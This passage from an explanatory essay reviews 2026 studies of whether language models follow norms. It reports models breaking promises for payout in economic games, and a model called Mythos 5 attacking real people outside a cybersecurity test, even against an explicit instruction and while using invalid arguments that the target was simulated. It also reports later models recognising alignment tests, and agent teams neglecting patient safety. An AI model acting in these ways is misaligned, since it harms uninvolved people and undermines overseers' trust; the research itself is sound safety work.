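*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested promises more directly. Nine language models each received an announcement they had supposedly made, saw the other players' announcements, and then chose privately what to do. In one game, three players each have 5 tokens and can contribute any number to a pool that grows by half and is divided equally. If all three keep a promise to give everything, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one gives nothing and the others keep the promise, that player gets 10 and the others get 5 each.

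Across six games, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, with individual models averaging between 29% and 68%. They used 73% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38% of the opportunities to gain by harming it. The difference could reflect some inherited restraint, although the two kinds of opportunity mostly came from different games.

Shi and colleagues set the models a demanding test. They told them to maximise their payout, wrote their promises for them and gave them no future rounds in which to protect a reputation. A person might treat the same instructions as permission to bluff. Even so, a norm of keeping promises that disappears under these conditions does not hold when breaking a promise raises the payout.

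### Recognising harm and acting anyway

An incident in July 2026 shows a similar gap in a more realistic setting. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's language model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not part of the exercise. The usual cyber safeguards were switched off, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

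In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include more and more evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

When given more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and go beyond its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked just as often as before. Even after the researchers added an explicit instruction in the summary not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they described the harm when asked directly.

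A model's ability to state a norm is therefore weak evidence that it will follow it. Mythos 5 also justified attacks with bad arguments that the target was simulated, and all the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured that conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training for task completion contributed, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this. If they are right, reinforcement learning would have made the model less likely to follow an inherited norm without removing its ability to describe that norm.

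In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 carried its attack through to the last stage in 60% of runs, while later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. This difference may overstate the improvement, because the later models more often recognised that they were in an alignment test. All these experiments involved cybersecurity challenges, so they don't show how often a similar gap would appear in other work.

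### Responsibility in teams of agents

A norm can also lapse because every agent leaves it to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. On the test data, treating just the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the budget.

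Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so greater capability didn't consistently widen or narrow the gap.

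On the sepsis task, agents in teams less often tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. The researchers estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team came from changes in these three behaviors:

| Arrangement | Increase in share of cases caught | Part explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 points | 84% |
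| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 points | 62% |

Chance could explain the group chat's increase. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either. Naming a safety lead with authority to change any part of the program largely restored the behavior seen with a single agent. The specification helped less and hardly affected whether agents tested the program or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made agents more cautious in their own parts. The two measures together worked most reliably, though the researchers could not explain the gap as clearly on the news task.

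In Hanabi, an engine works best with copies of itself. The teams here were also made up of copies of one model, but they still failed to do what the model did alone. Whether a norm holds can therefore depend on how a group divides its work as well as on what each member has learned.

People have the same problem. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that someone who witnesses an emergency is less likely to help if others seem to be present. The resemblance doesn't show that the models' failing comes from human text, because developers also train them to stay within their assigned tasks. That training is often sensible, but it could produce the same neglect in a team.
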